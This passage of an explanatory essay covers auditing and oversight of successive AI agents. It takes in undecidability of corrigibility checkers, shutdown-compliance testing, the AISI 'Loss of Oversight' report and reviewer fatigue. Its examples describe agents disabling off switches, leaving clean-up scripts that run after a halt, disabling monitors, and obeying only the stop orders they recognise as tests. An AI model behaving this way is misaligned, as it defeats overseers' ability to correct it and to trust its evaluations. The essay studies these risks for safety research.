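The result follows almost directly from the definition of such a rule, as Shkrob acknowledges, but it is useful because it shows when a decision has to come from somewhere else. The team could record more detail, for instance that only server A's copy has access to the test suite, withdraw one copy from consideration, or follow an outside rule, such as choosing the copy named in the deployment order. The serial numbers in Zhu and Wang's ledger would make the last option possible by letting the team name a copy. None of these steps shows that the chosen copy deserves the authority.

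The team can require both copies to halt without deciding which one is the successor. But it has to choose one if only a single agent may spend the budget or publish code.

### Searching the possible futures

A program can easily follow a known history by working out each set from the previous one. Shkrob also considers what could happen under any permitted sequence of changes. How hard this is to determine depends partly on whether the system can return to an earlier state, as it would if the team restored an old version under its old identity.

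| Question | No return to earlier states | Return allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Could some sequence split the stop behaviour? | Easy | Easy |
| Could some sequence lose it completely? | Hard (NP-complete) | Probably harder (PSPACE-complete) |
| Could some sequence offer a way to correct every wrongful exclusion so far? | Hard (NP-complete) | Probably harder (PSPACE-complete) |

A program can easily find a split because it needs to follow only two continuations at a time and check whether they ever differ. To find a complete loss, it has to follow all the continuations together, because the same sequence must end every one of them. "NP-complete" means that a program can quickly check a proposed sequence, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

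If the system can return to earlier states, the search may have to consider very long sequences. Shkrob's upper bound on the length of the shortest sequence the search is looking for is the number of states multiplied by 2ᶜ, where c is the largest number of properties in any state. With 10 states and at most 20 properties in each, the bound is about 10 million steps.

If the team denies authority to a copy that should have had it, that is a wrongful exclusion. Recognising one of the copy's descendants later could correct it. Shkrob proves that the chance to correct it can exist at every point in a history without anyone ever taking it.

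These results describe worst cases for systems whose properties are listed in full, and Shkrob cautions that they don't predict how hard it would be to audit a deployed system. They do show that the restrictions Zhu and Wang chose for safety in their protocol for replacing agents also make audits easier. Every generation in that protocol has exactly one parent and a new identity, so the possible histories form trees that a program can search quickly. Allowing branches to merge would make the search hard, and restoring a generation under its old identity would make it harder still.

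### Why no checker works for every agent

A record of changes doesn't help if an attacker has rewritten the agent, so the team would have to examine the agent itself to check whether it can still be corrected. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no procedure can do this for every agent. The proof uses the halting problem, a classical result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program eventually finishes.

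1. Suppose there were a checker that could take any agent and environment and always answer correctly whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.
2. Take any program P, and build an agent that runs P one step at a time. If P finishes, the agent disables its off switch. Otherwise it does nothing harmful.
3. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if P finishes.
4. The checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Since this works for every P, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

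Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can consult existing oversight methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. These methods may still catch many violations, but they can't guarantee that an agent will stay safe forever.

The theorem rules out a checker that works for every agent, but a team can still prove facts about a particular one. If the file system blocks every deletion that lacks a signed approval, and the agent can't bypass it, the team knows that the agent can't make unapproved deletions, whatever its model computes. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state an agent can reach, but in practice there are far too many.

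Checking becomes feasible if the verifier considers only a fixed number of steps, H. The verifier runs the agent many times in a simulated environment, stops each run after H steps and estimates how often the agent violates corrigibility. Nayebi shows that if H isn't too large, the computing time stays manageable because it grows polynomially with the size of the agent's description. The check can also protect privacy, so a company wouldn't have to show the verifier its model's weights.

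However, the test in the proof is weaker than the definition of safety it is supposed to check. The definition requires the chance of a violation within H steps to be exactly zero, but the test passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one quarter. An agent that disables its off switch in one run out of a hundred would normally pass. A stricter threshold and more runs would catch more such agents, but random runs alone can't establish that the chance is zero. The test also misses violations that happen after the last step. If each run ends at six in the evening, it can't detect a violation caused by a clean-up script set for midnight.

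### What a shutdown test shows about the next version

In a behavioural test of shutdown compliance, a team gives an agent a task, orders it to stop partway through, and records whether it does. Suppose the coding agent halts in all 300 test runs. An agent that failed 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰). The team therefore has good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent under the test conditions.

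Those conditions include the model, the harness, the tools and the wording of the order, and an upgrade can change any of them. In Hudson's experiment, three models almost stopped disabling a monitor when only the prompt changed. Changing the model could make as much difference. A single refusal shows that the tested agent can refuse, but doesn't show that its successor will.

A test of one agent also gives little evidence about its descendants. To cover them, the testers would have to let the agent start a subagent and schedule a job before ordering it to halt, then keep watching until after the job is due. Otherwise, they could see the agent halt in all 300 runs and miss that its scheduled scripts still ran every time.

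Versions are harder to compare if agents can recognise tests. Suppose an agent ignores 5 per cent of stop orders in ordinary use but obeys every order it recognises as part of a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of 1 per cent. If its successor recognises 98 per cent, they will measure 0.1 per cent. The successor would look ten times safer, although it would still ignore 5 per cent of stop orders in ordinary use.

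This is known as evaluation gaming. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, discusses it as one of several concerns, drawing on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities. Taylor (2026), introducing the report on the forum LessWrong, writes that gaming already threatens the validity of some audits for misalignment. Taylor's examples are the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic describes its own tests, and a study of training against scheming. The same ability can also undermine training, since a model that recognises training may behave well only until it ends.

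### Reasoning and memory that people can read

Current models write out step-by-step reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. Teams can read it to catch some problems that tests miss, and Taylor calls it the most informative signal for monitoring today. If the coding agent writes that it will move its work to another server before the six o'clock halt, a reviewer can intervene first.

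This source of evidence may not last, because models may stop reasoning in text that people can follow as companies scale up training and try new designs. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason in internal numbers instead of words will become standard. Without readable reasoning, reviewers would have to rely more on the agent's actions. That works when an action is plainly incriminating, such as deleting a log, but not when it looks like a coding agent's normal work, such as scheduling a clean-up script.

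Memory could become harder to inspect too. Today's systems mostly store their memories as text, so the team can search the notes its new agent inherited and check whether the rule "ask before deleting" is still there. Future systems may store memories as vectors, which are lists of numbers, or keep changing their weights between sessions. The team would then have to infer from the agent's behaviour whether the rule had survived.

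Other methods aren't ready to fill the gap. Some companies have begun to use simple probes, which look for particular patterns inside a model, but more advanced ways of examining a model's internals are still experimental. Developers can also train models to confess misbehaviour, but a model might learn to confess only during training.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that current oversight will probably erode unless someone intervenes, and they describe more than twenty ways this could happen. They base this conclusion largely on expert judgement about future systems, and any one of these ways may never occur. Taylor personally thinks present oversight is "pretty decent", though not great.

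The report recommends that developers track and publish changes in the properties that oversight relies on, preserve those properties by design, and invest in newer methods as fallbacks. A team choosing a successor would therefore compare how easy each candidate is to inspect as well as how it scores. A new agent with unreadable notes could pass the same shutdown tests as the old one and still be harder to correct, because the team would take longer to notice problems.

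### The person doing the checking

The overseer can also change over successive versions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. It builds on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge identified an "irony of automation": as automation takes over more of a job, the operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

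There is evidence that users stop paying close attention to approval requests when they receive many of them. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to trust that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Even experts rely too much on an agent when the work is slightly outside their field, such as code in an unfamiliar programming language. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions.

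This evidence supports the claim that people often supervise agents badly, but it gives weaker support to the claim that supervising agents makes them worse at it. Some of it concerns declining attention during a long session rather than a lasting loss of skill, and some concerns writing essays rather than overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research and self-reports and doesn't follow overseers over several generations of agents. Loss of skill is still a plausible risk for the software team. An engineer who used to write the tests herself may have spent a year only approving changes to them by the time she has to judge the agent's successor.

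Training could make the decline worse. Suppose tired reviewers approve short, confident plans more readily than detailed ones, and the developer trains the next agent on those approvals. The next agent will produce more plans that are easy to approve, which gives the reviewers even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a developer uses approval as a measure of good work. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and haven't measured it.

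They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent follows a plan with many steps and takes actions that the user has to authorise. That makes agents harder to adapt to, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt, which is more persuasive for a team that replaces its agent every few months.

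They propose changes to both the software and the organisation:

| Problem | Remedy | How the software team might use it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's suggestion shapes the reviewer's opinion | Have the reviewer record a view first | She lists the files she would delete before seeing the agent's list |
| Too many small requests | Review related actions together, and let programs check what needs no judgement | A program checks that each file has a backup, and she then reviews all forty deletions at once |
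| Fatigue | Breaks, shifts and rotation | A colleague takes over the approvals after two hours |
| Lost skills | Regular work without the agent | She writes some of the tests herself every week |
| A motive to approve | Separate the reviewer from those who benefit | The reviewer isn't responsible for the release deadline |

Some of these remedies reduce the convenience that leads people to use agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Extra checks can also add to the fatigue they are meant to prevent. For example, requiring fresh approval after every change could produce so many requests that people would probably read the later ones less carefully.

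A team can check whether a reviewer is still effective, without relying on her to notice her own decline, by planting known errors in the agent's output. Suppose the software team adds 20 wrong deletions a month to the agent's proposals, and the harness prevents them from taking effect. If the reviewer catches 18 in January and 11 in June, her detection rate has fallen from 90 to 55 per cent, and the team can arrange a break, a rotation or retraining.

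Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, and a successor may make different ones. Planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If managers use the scores to judge staff, reviewers may learn to spot the planted errors instead of checking the agent's work.
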